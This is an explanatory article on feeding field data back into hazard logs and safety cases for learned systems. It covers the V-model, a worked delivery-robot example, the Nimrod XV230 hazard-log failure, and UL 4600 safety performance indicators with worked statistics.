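# Feeding field data back into hazard logs and design revisions for learned systems

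## The V-model, the hazard log and the path back from operation

Safety engineering is the practice of working out in advance how a machine could hurt people, then changing the machine until society will tolerate the remaining risk. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, railways and reactors, and the methods rely on engineers being able to write down what a system should do before they build it. More and more systems now get part of their behaviour from training on data, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, the software that flags a tumour on a scan, or a chatbot. Nobody has written down everything such a *learned system* will do, so people discover some of its dangers only when it is in use. Safety then depends heavily on how those discoveries reach the engineers and the documents that support the claim of safety.

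### The V-model and what comes after it

Engineers usually develop safety-critical systems using the V-model. They favour it because it starts from safety requirements and is meant to expose errors early, when they cost least to fix, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) teaches the V-model to state and local transport agencies.

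For example, the makers of a small robot that delivers meals along the pavement start at the top of the V's left leg by writing down the need, which is to deliver meals without harming anyone on the pavement or blocking their way. One level down, they turn this need into system requirements, such as that the robot must give way to any person whose path will cross its own within three seconds. High-level design divides the work among cameras, a component that predicts where people will go, a planner and brakes. Detailed design specifies each part. At the bottom of the V, the makers build the hardware, write the code and train the models.

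The right leg of the V goes back up through the same levels. Unit tests check each part against its detailed design, and subsystem tests check groups of parts against the high-level design. System verification checks the whole robot against its requirements, and validation, at the top, checks the robot against the original need. A robot can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the requirement covers only people on foot, a robot can meet it and still block a wheelchair.

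Operation comes after all this, and the diagrams show little of it. FHWA's simplest drawing stops at validation. In the fuller version in *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, operations and maintenance are at the top of the right leg, followed by changes and upgrades, with retirement slightly apart. FHWA expects agencies to update a system as needs and technology evolve, but neither drawing shows how a problem during operation becomes a new requirement at the top of the left leg.

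### What the hazard log and the safety case hold

A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The robot cutting across a wheelchair is a hazard, and the rider's broken wrist is the harm. A *cause* is whatever triggers the hazard, such as a prediction component that misjudges how wheelchairs turn. A *mitigation* is a measure that removes the hazard or makes the harm less likely or less severe. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks mitigations by how well they tend to work. From best to worst, they are designing the hazard out, altering the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and using signs, procedures and training.

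The same standard rates risk with a simple matrix. Engineers pick one of four severity categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and one of five probability levels, from Improbable to Frequent. The matrix converts the pair into a risk level of Low, Medium, Serious or High. A sixth probability level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is gone. Engineers cannot assign it on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive.

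Engineers keep all this in a *hazard log*, an up-to-date record of each hazard's causes, risk rating, mitigations, evidence, owner and status. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, calls for an update whenever a relevant incident occurs, including during testing, and whenever new information emerges about an existing hazard. Staff close entries but never delete them. Each mitigation has its own owner, because different people are usually responsible for design changes, training courses and operating rules.

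The log feeds into the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for using a robot on wide suburban pavements gives little support for using it on narrow city ones.

*Field data* are records of how the system behaves in real use or road tests: incidents, near misses, complaints and routine logs. The routine logs supply the *exposure*, the number of miles, encounters or uses in which an event could have occurred. Without it, a count of failures can't be converted into a failure rate. Carmakers also use the word in another sense. In the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, exposure is a rating from E1 to E4 of how probable a situation is (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*).

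Safety staff also distinguish *lagging indicators*, which count harm or incidents that have already happened, from *leading indicators*, which track problems that could lead to harm. Missed detections that hurt nobody are leading indicators, and engineers usually have far more of them to learn from than collisions, which are lagging indicators. An indicator becomes a safety performance indicator when engineers give it a threshold and tie it to a claim in the safety case.

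### Seven steps back

Standards divide the return path in different ways. Seven steps cover it, and together they form the *safety feedback loop*.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Artefact that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Logs, near misses, complaints, injury reports | A preserved event record, with software version and exposure | Event database |
| Triage | The event record | A judgement of urgency; interim limits if needed | Operating limits |
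| Record | The triaged event | A new or reopened entry with a fresh risk rating and owners | Hazard log |
| Find the cause | The entry, raw logs, training data, requirements | Causes with evidence behind them | Requirements |
| Revise | Causes and new requirements | A candidate design revision | Training data, model, other software, procedures or operating limits |
| Verify | The candidate and data kept out of training | Failure rates for old and new versions; a list of regressions | Test set |
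| Close | Test results and remaining risk | A signed acceptance, a release and a monitoring threshold | Safety case; status in the hazard log |

A *regression* is a behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. A *design revision* can affect any part of the system, including the people who run it. After a Serve Robotics delivery robot shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, the company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the wall. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*, the company updated the robots' perception software and hardware and changed how they operate near shelters.

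### One entry, carried through

The robot and all the figures in the following example are invented, but the mechanism comes from a real incident. On 12 September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a man with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter, and then braked. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead caused the robot to impede him. The robot then came to a full stop, which the company considers its fail-safe state, and Chaney ran into it as he accelerated to get around.

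In the invented case, a powered wheelchair meets a robot on a pavement 1.6 metres wide. The robot's prediction component forecasts that the rider will sidestep as someone on foot would. The robot steers into the wheelchair's path, detects a person close by and stops abruptly. The wheelchair hits it, one wheel drops off the kerb, and the rider is bruised.

**Capture.** Staff save the footage, the planner's log and the software version, then search 90 days of fleet logs for encounters with wheelchair users. They find 2,400. Robots failed to yield in 36 of them, or 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for people on foot. Reviewers do part of this search by eye because a detector that misses wheelchairs would also leave them out of the count.

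During triage, a safety engineer decides the problem cannot wait for a new model. The same day, the company caps the robots' speed and withdraws them from pavements narrower than two metres.

**Record.** The administrator reopens the log's closed entry for failure to yield to pedestrians. The severity rating rises because a fall from the kerb could leave a lasting injury, and the likelihood rating rises because 36 failures in three months make a mishap more likely than anyone had assumed. The entry had listed the full stop as a mitigation, and now also lists it as a suspected cause.

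*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors of learned components by origin: a fault in the dataset, a gap in the specification of the data, or use in the wrong operating domain. Here the investigators find a gap in the specification, which didn't ask for more than the 60 clips showing a wheelchair among the 40,000 used in training. They also find that the hand-written stopping rule ignores whether the robot is blocking someone's way. They therefore need two new requirements: the robot must give way to wheelchair and scooter users in at least 995 of 1,000 encounters, and it must clear the path before stopping wherever there is room.

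**Revise.** Developers add 24 of the 36 recorded failures to the training data, along with new recordings made with paid wheelchair users. The other 12 go to a separate test team. Programmers rewrite the stopping rule.

**Verify.** The testers run the old and new versions through 1,200 encounters that the developers have never seen. The old version fails 18. The first candidate fails none, but it also halts for parked bicycles and pushchairs, sometimes on a kerb ramp, where it blocks the people the change should protect, so the testers reject it. A second candidate fails once and makes no more needless stops than the old version. With one failure in 1,200, the testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.4%, provided the test encounters resemble those on the street.

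**Close.** An authorized manager accepts the remaining risk, and the company releases the update. The safety case gains a separate claim about wheelchair users, with a threshold for the rate of missed yields. The entry stays open until the company has confirmed every mitigation, as ASEMS recommends. After three months the fleet has logged 4 failures in 2,600 encounters, and the administrator closes the entry.

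| Field | Before the collision | After "record" | At closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot fails to yield to a pedestrian | Robot fails to yield to anyone on the pavement, including wheelchair and scooter users | Unchanged |
| Possible harm | Bruises or a sprain | Lasting injury from a fall off the kerb | Unchanged |
| Causes | Blocked sensor; late detection | Also suspected: wrong prediction of the chair's path; full stop in that path | Too few wheelchairs in the training data; stopping rule ignores the robot's own position |
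| Risk | Marginal, Remote: Medium | Critical, Occasional: Serious | Critical, Remote: Medium |
| Mitigations | Yielding model; full stop near people | Also a speed cap and no narrow pavements | Retrained model; new stopping rule; no narrow pavements |
| Evidence | 500 test encounters, all with walkers | None valid for wheelchair users | 1 failure in 1,200 tests; 4 in 2,600 field encounters |
| Owners | Head of perception | Heads of perception and operations | Unchanged |
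| Status | Closed | Open | Closed, with monitoring |

The final risk level is Medium, the same as the first rating, but the first rating was a mistake and the final one is supported by evidence. Severity has not come back down, because retraining made the collision rarer but did not reduce the harm it would cause.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

In a conventional system, the investigators would have compared the robot's behaviour with a written rule, but for a learned component that rule is partly missing. The National Academies committee treats the training examples as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The robot's written requirement used the word "person", but its training data in effect narrowed this to "person who walks", which no reviewer could have seen from the requirements document. Statistical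 learning makes this worse, because training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. A system can also learn the wrong cue, as in the committee's example of one that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

Repairing a learned system also differs from repairing ordinary code. A programmer who changes one line of code can still break something, but can usually trace which other parts depend on that line. Retraining adjusts many numbers at once, and the effects can appear far from the fault. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this in driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. They built scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, then generated more training scenes of the kinds each model failed most. When they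 trained on the new scenes alone, error on the original driving tasks rose by 41.3%. When half the training mix was old data, it rose by 4.3%, so replaying old data greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

An earlier repair can also make a later one less effective. When Luo and colleagues trained one of the models, AutoVLA, only to stop before the line at stop signs, it did so in 90% of cases, but it reached only 60% when they started from the version that had already had the pedestrian training.

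An improved average can hide such losses. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on further training of a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Accuracy on routine perception and prediction rose by 5.93 percentage points, but accuracy on safety-critical prediction, such as whether a pedestrian means to cross, fell by 1.82 points. The drop was a net loss of 12 correct answers out of roughly 660, so chance may explain part of it. But the paper plausibly attributes the drop to the training reward, which gave every question equal weight, so the model could gain more from the easy ones.

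Language model researchers count these losses item by item. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses *negative flip* to mean a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. If an update corrects 50 answers and spoils 30, the average reflects only the net gain of 20, while the negative flip count is 30. Those 30 matter more for a hazard log, since any of them may belong to an entry that somebody has already closed.

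Verification also changes. An engineer can read the new code for the hand-written stopping rule and see that it checks the robot's position, but nobody can read a retrained network that way. The National Academies committee concludes that verification of such components has to rely on testing, including tests that estimate error rates. An error rate holds only for the mix of situations tested, and its reliability depends on how many there were. Luo and colleagues also tried one model on a full-sized car, where safe passages rose from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5. That is encouraging, but two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

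A better rate also doesn't show that the system has learned the intended behaviour. When Luo and colleagues left out the control scenes, which had a parked vehicle but no pedestrian, the share of test scenes without a collision rose to 94% because the model was braking indiscriminately. Even in the properly trained models, most of the gain came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, and braking once the pedestrian had appeared remained limited. A log entry that recorded only "collisions down" would leave this out, and the next hazard might be a pedestrian who appears where there is no parked vehicle to slow down for.

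### Data for training and data for evidence

Companies that run learned systems already send a great deal of field data back to their developers. Ullrich and colleagues describe how the carmaker Tesla does this with its "data engine". A trained network runs in customers' cars without controlling them, which engineers call shadow mode. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when its outputs look inconsistent. Software labels those moments, developers retrain the network and test it, and the new version goes back into shadow mode. This is an efficient way to improve a product, but Ullrich and colleagues point out that moving a network from shadow mode to actual control also requires a safety argument. They found that Tesla had published nothing further about its own.

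Developers who use field records for training want as many hard cases as possible. Safety engineers who use the same records as evidence want a representative sample of all cases, along with a measure of exposure such as distance driven. Moments selected because something looked wrong can't give a failure rate for ordinary driving, however many are collected. Once an example has been used in training, good performance on it may show only that the network has learned that example.

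The remedy is to divide the data before anyone trains on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a process in which developers can use only one of two separately generated datasets and independent testers hold the other. The National Academies committee also wants the test team to write its own data requirements, so that the tests don't repeat an omission in the developers' specification. Luo and colleagues did not use their sealed test set for any training decision. This separation may be difficult for a small operator with 36 recorded failures, because the developers can't learn from any failure reserved for the testers.

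Using field data for training produces a new model, while using it as evidence leads to a decision about whether an old claim still holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field evidence as the main resource for keeping an automated vehicle's safety argument valid over its life. Abbaspour and colleagues note that under ISO/PAS 8800, the recent specification for AI in road vehicles, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates monitoring, which detects a mismatch, from adaptation, which changes the model, and from the renewal of assurance. It states, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." It proposes running a candidate first on frozen test suites, then in shadow mode or on a small part of the fleet, before giving it full authority. It also reports that there is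 still little direct evidence that the renewal can be automated for a continuously updated system.

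## The Nimrod hazard log

Probably the best-documented failure of a hazard log concerns the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that entered service with Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. The log failed because of how several organisations filled it in, read it and signed it. An opaque model can't be blamed, because nothing in the aircraft's behaviour was learned from data and engineers had drawn every pipe and duct that mattered in the accident.

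### What the record must hold

MIL-STD-882E, the American system-safety standard, prescribes the contents of a hazard log, which it calls a hazard tracking system. AcqNotes' *Identify and Document Hazards* lists eight required fields: the hazard, its associated mishaps, the risk assessments, the mitigations identified, the mitigations selected, the status, the verification that the risk fell, and each formal acceptance of risk. Because identified and selected mitigations have separate fields, a later reader can see which ones the programme rejected. Both the contractor and the government must have access to the log.

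Engineers give each hazard an initial risk rating and a target rating, then rate it again for particular events, such as a flight test or entry into service. Before anyone faces the risk, an official must formally accept it. A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk, but a Serious risk goes to a more senior executive, and a High risk goes to the official in charge of acquisition for the whole service. A representative of the users must also agree to any Serious or High risk, as AcqNotes' *Accept Risk and Document* explains. An acceptance covers one configuration of the system, used in stated conditions. If mishap reports or user feedback later show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

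ANSI's catalogue page *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists Edition E, from 2012, as the most recent. The Nimrod came under British rules with their own risk categories, but the fields in the American standard are useful for assessing its log.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and collected in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment on the starboard side. A duct carrying hot air from the engines ran through the same bay. Haddon-Cave later gave the temperature of the pipes as 400 degrees in a lecture, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).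 The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

The official *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230* describes how the fire spread. Fuel probably reached the hot metal through a gap between two types of insulation. The fire broke through the pressure hull, and the hydraulics and flying controls probably failed. After about five minutes, fuel in the tank at the base of the starboard wing began to boil, and the tank eventually ruptured and exploded. The aircraft began to break up about 1,000 feet above the ground.

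Investigators had to work this out largely from photographs and recovered recordings, because enemy forces cut short their time at the site and most of the wreckage then disappeared. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, treats the hot duct as the certain source of ignition but only ranks the possible sources of fuel. It lists an overflow as the most likely, a leaking fuel coupling as second, and a burst duct that damaged a coupling as a distant third.

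The danger had built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 to feed a Supplementary Cooling Pack (SCP), and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The aircraft had carried hot ducts close to fuel for three decades by the time anyone wrote a safety case.

### Entry H73

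British regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's builders, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

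The Review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was entry H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed and SCP duct.

| Date | Event | State of entry H73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | BAE Systems analyses the aircraft's hazards | Identified, but not properly assessed |
| 2004 | BAE Systems hands over its work | "Open" and "Unclassified" |
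| 22 November 2004 | Ground check finds a burst SCP duct on another Nimrod, XV227 | No reassessment |
| By March 2005 | Project team rates the outstanding hazards and completes the safety case | "Tolerable" |
| 2 September 2006 | Fire on XV230 | Hazard realised |

A sound hazard log can contain open entries. The status field in the Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* procedure separates new hazards and those awaiting confirmation of their mitigations from those whose risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". While H73 was open, the log correctly showed that work remained. The log became dangerous when the project team rated the hazard "Tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered manifestly inadequate, because the entry then looked settled with no sound evidence behind it.

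George Baber, the officer who led the project team, told the inquest that the team had made a mistake in grading an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, according to Army Technology. BBC News, in *Nimrod downed by 'design flaw'*, reports him saying that the grading took place at a meeting in August 2004, but according to the Review, the project team rated H73 after the handover. In either case, the safety case remained unfinished for about four months after the duct burst on XV227, and the team could have reconsidered the grading.

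One step on a probability scale can change who reviews a hazard. On the American matrix, a Catastrophic hazard rated Improbable is a Medium risk, which a programme manager can accept alone. If it is rated Remote, one level higher, it is a Serious risk, and both a more senior official and the users' representative must agree to it. The British categories differed, but in any scheme where the rating determines how senior the approver must be, an optimistic probability can keep a hazard from more senior review.

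### Earlier events in the fleet

Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave calls this "normalization of deviance", meaning that people got used to a fault because nothing terrible had followed from it. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* also finds that nobody monitored trends in the leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. Nobody therefore combined the individual repairs into a failure rate that could have contradicted the rating. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the ministry also did not consider what fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados meant for aircraft of similar design.

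Kirkup (2007) reported in *The Scotsman*, in *MoD refuses request to fit Nimrods with new safety system*, that a burst duct on Nimrod XV227 had blasted air at around 230°C against the airframe, burning through cables and metal and damaging seals around the fuel tanks. An RAF unit inquiry blamed corrosion and made seven recommendations. In June 2007 a minister told Parliament the status of each recommendation, and Da4orce (2007) copied the answer to a pilots' forum in *Nimrod Information*.

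The ministry had replaced the duct on every aircraft in service, publicised the incident among air engineers and amended the crews' reference cards. More than two years after the burst, it was still working on a policy for how long ducts should stay in service. It had rejected a system to warn crews of hot-air leaks from the duct. The minister called the failure "an isolated incident" and pointed out that the original duct had lasted 25 years without a fault. Fitting the warning system would also have taken several years, and the Nimrod was due to retire early in the next decade.

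This reasoning addresses the risk of a burst duct, since a new duct might well have outlasted the aircraft. It doesn't address H73, which was about a hot duct near fuel, because a new duct runs just as hot. The rejected warning system would probably not have saved XV230 either, because in the Review's most likely sequence the duct was intact and fuel reached it. The burst mattered more as a reason to re-examine everything around the duct, which is why the Review calls it a missed "wake up call".

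The minister's answer also conflicts with the inquiry's report. He said that the SCP duct was the only one whose failure would have gone undetected. According to an extract from the report that Tappers Dad posted in *Nimrod Information*, the cross-bleed duct also had no leak warning where it passed through the bomb bay. Linking the inquiry to H73 in the hazard log would have given someone a reason to resolve the discrepancy.

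In terms of the seven-step feedback loop, the RAF captured the event and the ministry revised the part, but nobody recorded what the event meant for the hazard. The recommendations covered maintenance, warning systems and training, but none required anyone to revisit the safety case.

### The record and the people around it

Haddon-Cave found the record itself riddled with errors of fact, analysis and risk rating. Many open hazards carried only a vague recommendation for "further work", and the safety case failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the bay. Better engineering analysis could have corrected these faults without changing the organisations involved.

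He also criticised how people handled the record. He found that BAE Systems had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it was leaving open or unclassified. The project team had given the task to a relatively junior person and failed to read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading any of the reports. At RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The shared access that the American standard requires would have done little to help customers who did not read the reports they already had.

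Haddon-Cave also attributed much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it came from when the aircraft were younger and in an earlier configuration, before the RAF began flying them heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Under the American rule that an acceptance covers only one configuration and stated conditions, changes like these would have called for a new decision.

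The incentives discouraged such a decision. The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 the way to get ahead was to be "on top of your budget". In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands on the Nimrod fleet. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisations. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement also kept the old aircraft flying longer than planned. The Review considers these pressures a significant cause of the accident, but says they explain the individual failures without excusing them.

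Haddon-Cave was confident that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That assumes someone would have acted on it, and there is some reason to doubt this because the ministry refused the leak warning, citing time and the aircraft's retirement date. A quicker remedy was to stop refuelling in the air, as the Nimrod MR2 fleet did after the accident, according to a ministry statement carried by Wired-Gov. A correct rating for H73 could have led to that restriction two years earlier, though it would have significantly limited operations.

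### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave came to believe the problem extended well beyond one aircraft. He calls it "paper safety", where documents replace the work they should describe. Consultants wrote military safety cases in back offices and made them long to justify their invoices. The safety cases described ageing aircraft as designed rather than as flown, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, several years before the Nimrod Review.

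Hazard logs can help create an illusion of safety. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Tim Kelly of the University of York describes safety cases that claim engineers have acceptably mitigated every identified hazard, but refer the reader to a log where the argument is much less straightforward. Haddon-Cave also warns about Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw a safety argument as a tree of claims and evidence. If the top box contains the claim that the system is safe, the people drawing the tree may just look for material to put underneath it.

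Kelly's colleague Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, thinks the notation is adequate but the process needs fixing. In his method, authors write one layer of the argument, list the ways it could be wrong, and address those challenges before writing the next layer. The main argument may contain only material on the causal chain to a hazard, which excludes material about staff competence or company procedures. For H73, an obvious challenge would have been how to put out a fire in the bay. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, which makes the steps clear but cannot show that they would work with a tight budget or an uninterested customer.

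### Responses and later practice

BAE Systems first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ asked for time to digest the findings and promised to learn from them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE Systems also accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its internal procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologised unreservedly. The Ministry of Defence and the RAF apologised too.

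In his public statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted that the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*. It agreed to set up an independent airworthiness regulator, now the Military Aviation Authority, and a new structure of "duty holders", people who answer personally for the risks of flying. Haddon-Cave had also asked for one concise "Risk Case" per aircraft type, backed by a single risk register, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major part in writing it. The regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "Air System Safety Case" instead of "Risk Case", though it uses the Nimrod to teach the common pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to safety cases has a similar list of pitfalls in an appendix for civil nuclear inspectors.

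The Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* (2007), issued after the accident but two years before the Review, already called for a "live" record and regular reviews, so the instructions for hazard logs needed less reform. The larger change was in who checks that people follow them and who is accountable for the result. In *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, a retrospective published in September 2026 by DE&S, the ministry's procurement body, officials credit the Review with lasting improvements in scrutiny and accountability. One of them, the engineering director Stephen Wilcock, also writes that defence again faces "significant resource challenges" and that these must not distract it from safety.

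## What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 require after release

Nobody monitored the trend in the Nimrod's fuel leaks, so no number of leaks could have counted against the "Tolerable" rating. Two newer standards for road vehicles call on manufacturers to set up such monitoring before release and continue it for as long as the vehicles are in use. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless taxis. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken.

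UL issued the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, for light vehicles (Fratrik and Nneji, *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, 2020). The third edition followed in March 2023 and added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026 ANSI's online shop still listed that edition as the most recent (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). The standard lists what a manufacturer's safety case should address, though UL warns that the list is not exhaustive. It sets no maximum crash rate. It covers infrastructure, services and support processes wherever they affect safety, but not how well a human driver supervises the system.

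### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a "metric supported by evidence" that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim ...", as quoted in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). Philip Koopman (UL 4600's main author) and Aaron Kane worked out this wording in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Before that, the standard described SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety, and people tended to apply the term to metrics that had little to do with safety.

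Under this definition, the metric must come from measurement, so a failure rate that engineers have only calculated doesn't qualify. It also needs a threshold, because a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough if the car's other sensors catch the ones it misses, but dangerous otherwise. Comparing the metric with the threshold must bear on a particular claim in the safety case, and somebody has to deal with that claim if the metric is on the wrong side.

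A measure that no claim in the safety case depends on is a key performance indicator, not an SPI. Koopman and Kane give the example of smooth cornering. Passengers like it, and jerky cornering might even correlate with a higher crash rate, but smoothness is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. SPIs can also measure things other than driving, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or significant defects per thousand lines of code. Aviation uses the term more narrowly, for metrics from the operational phase.

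Crossing an indicator's threshold is evidence against the claim, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even when its threshold hasn't been crossed. For example, a delivery robot could regularly fail to yield to wheelchair users while its failure rate for all pedestrians stayed below the threshold, because few pedestrians use wheelchairs.

### Define, collect, improve

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 requires manufacturers to include safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case (clause 16.1.1) and covers how to define them (16.2.1 to 16.2.5). Manufacturers must then collect SPI violations, meaning crossed thresholds, along with the underlying metric data (16.3.1), and use what they find to improve the product (16.3.2). They must also use other data to check and improve how well the SPIs predict trouble (16.3.3).

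"Improve" has a broad meaning here. Fratrik and Nneji trace violations to faults in testing, operations, procedures or training data, and expect the findings to change the vehicle's design, the safety case and the risk evaluation. A team that only retrains its model has done only part of this work. Similarly, the Nimrod's maintainers replaced the burst duct but did not revise the safety case.

Other chapters also require manufacturers to link SPI data to the product version that produced them. Otherwise, a count could mix results from the old and new models. When manufacturers assess a software update, they must also consider whether the SPIs need to change. Indicators that engineers chose for the old model's weaknesses may not cover those of a retrained one.

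Under a note in chapter 16, manufacturers cannot rely on lagging indicators alone and also need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Lagging indicators reveal a problem only after an incident, and the first incident may injure someone. Collisions are also so rare that a long run without one may be weak evidence of safety.

### Six missed pedestrians in 40,000 encounters

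The two kinds of indicator can give different results, as in this hypothetical example of a driverless taxi fleet. One claim in the operator's safety case is that the perception software misses no more than one pedestrian per 10,000 encounters. The fleet has 40,000 encounters in one month, so four misses would be within the claimed rate, but reviewers find six. Nobody is hit, because in each case a second sensor detects the person or the person steps back.

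The lagging indicator, collisions with pedestrians, is still at zero. A fleet that missed ten times as many pedestrians as the claim allows would average 40 misses a month. If one miss in 200 ends in a collision, that fleet would still have no collisions in about 82% of months. An operator who counted only collisions could run it for months believing it was safe.

The leading indicator has crossed its threshold, but six misses are weak evidence that the true rate is too high. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and misses occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four. The probability of six or more is

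P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − e⁻⁴ (1 + 4 + 4²/2! + 4³/3! + 4⁴/4! + 4⁵/5!) ≈ 0.21

The observed rate is 1.5 misses per 10,000 encounters, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.3. A fleet exactly at the limit would do this badly in about one month out of five. The claim could be true, or the software could be missing three times as many pedestrians as the limit allows.

| True misses per 10,000 encounters | Average count in 40,000 | Chance of crossing the threshold (five or more) | Chance of six or more |
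|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 (the limit) | 4 | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | 8 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 12 | 99% | 98% |

The threshold can also fail to flag a fleet that exceeds the permitted rate. A fleet with twice that rate would stay within the threshold in one month out of ten. Staying within it falls far short of supporting the claim. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the operator would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and even one miss in 40,000 would be too many.

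On a literal reading of the definition, the claim is now false. But Koopman and Kane point out that if the safety case budgets for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't necessarily invalidate it. Staff have to check the history of the whole fleet to see whether the incident is the budgeted one or part of a trend of too many. The same reasoning applies to the six misses. The team should act on the crossing, but they can't conclude from it alone what is wrong, or even that anything is.

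First, they should check that the six misses are all real, distinct, and from the same software version. They should check the 40,000 encounters as carefully, because an error there would distort the rate just as much.

The team should also limit the risk straight away, for example by lowering the taxis' speed wherever pedestrians are common, because waiting for clear statistical evidence would take too long. If misses continued at 1.5 per 10,000 encounters, it would take about 160,000 more encounters, or four months, to show that the true rate was unlikely to be at the limit. By then the fleet would have missed another 24 pedestrians. A fleet at the limit would miss that many or more only about 4% of the time.

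Meanwhile, investigators can look for the cause of each miss without settling the overall rate. Suppose five of the six misses happened at dusk, which accounts for only 5,000 of the encounters. At the permitted rate, five or more misses in that many encounters would happen less than once in 5,000 such months. But investigators who compare enough subgroups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, so they should test the link to dusk on dusk recordings that nobody has reviewed yet.

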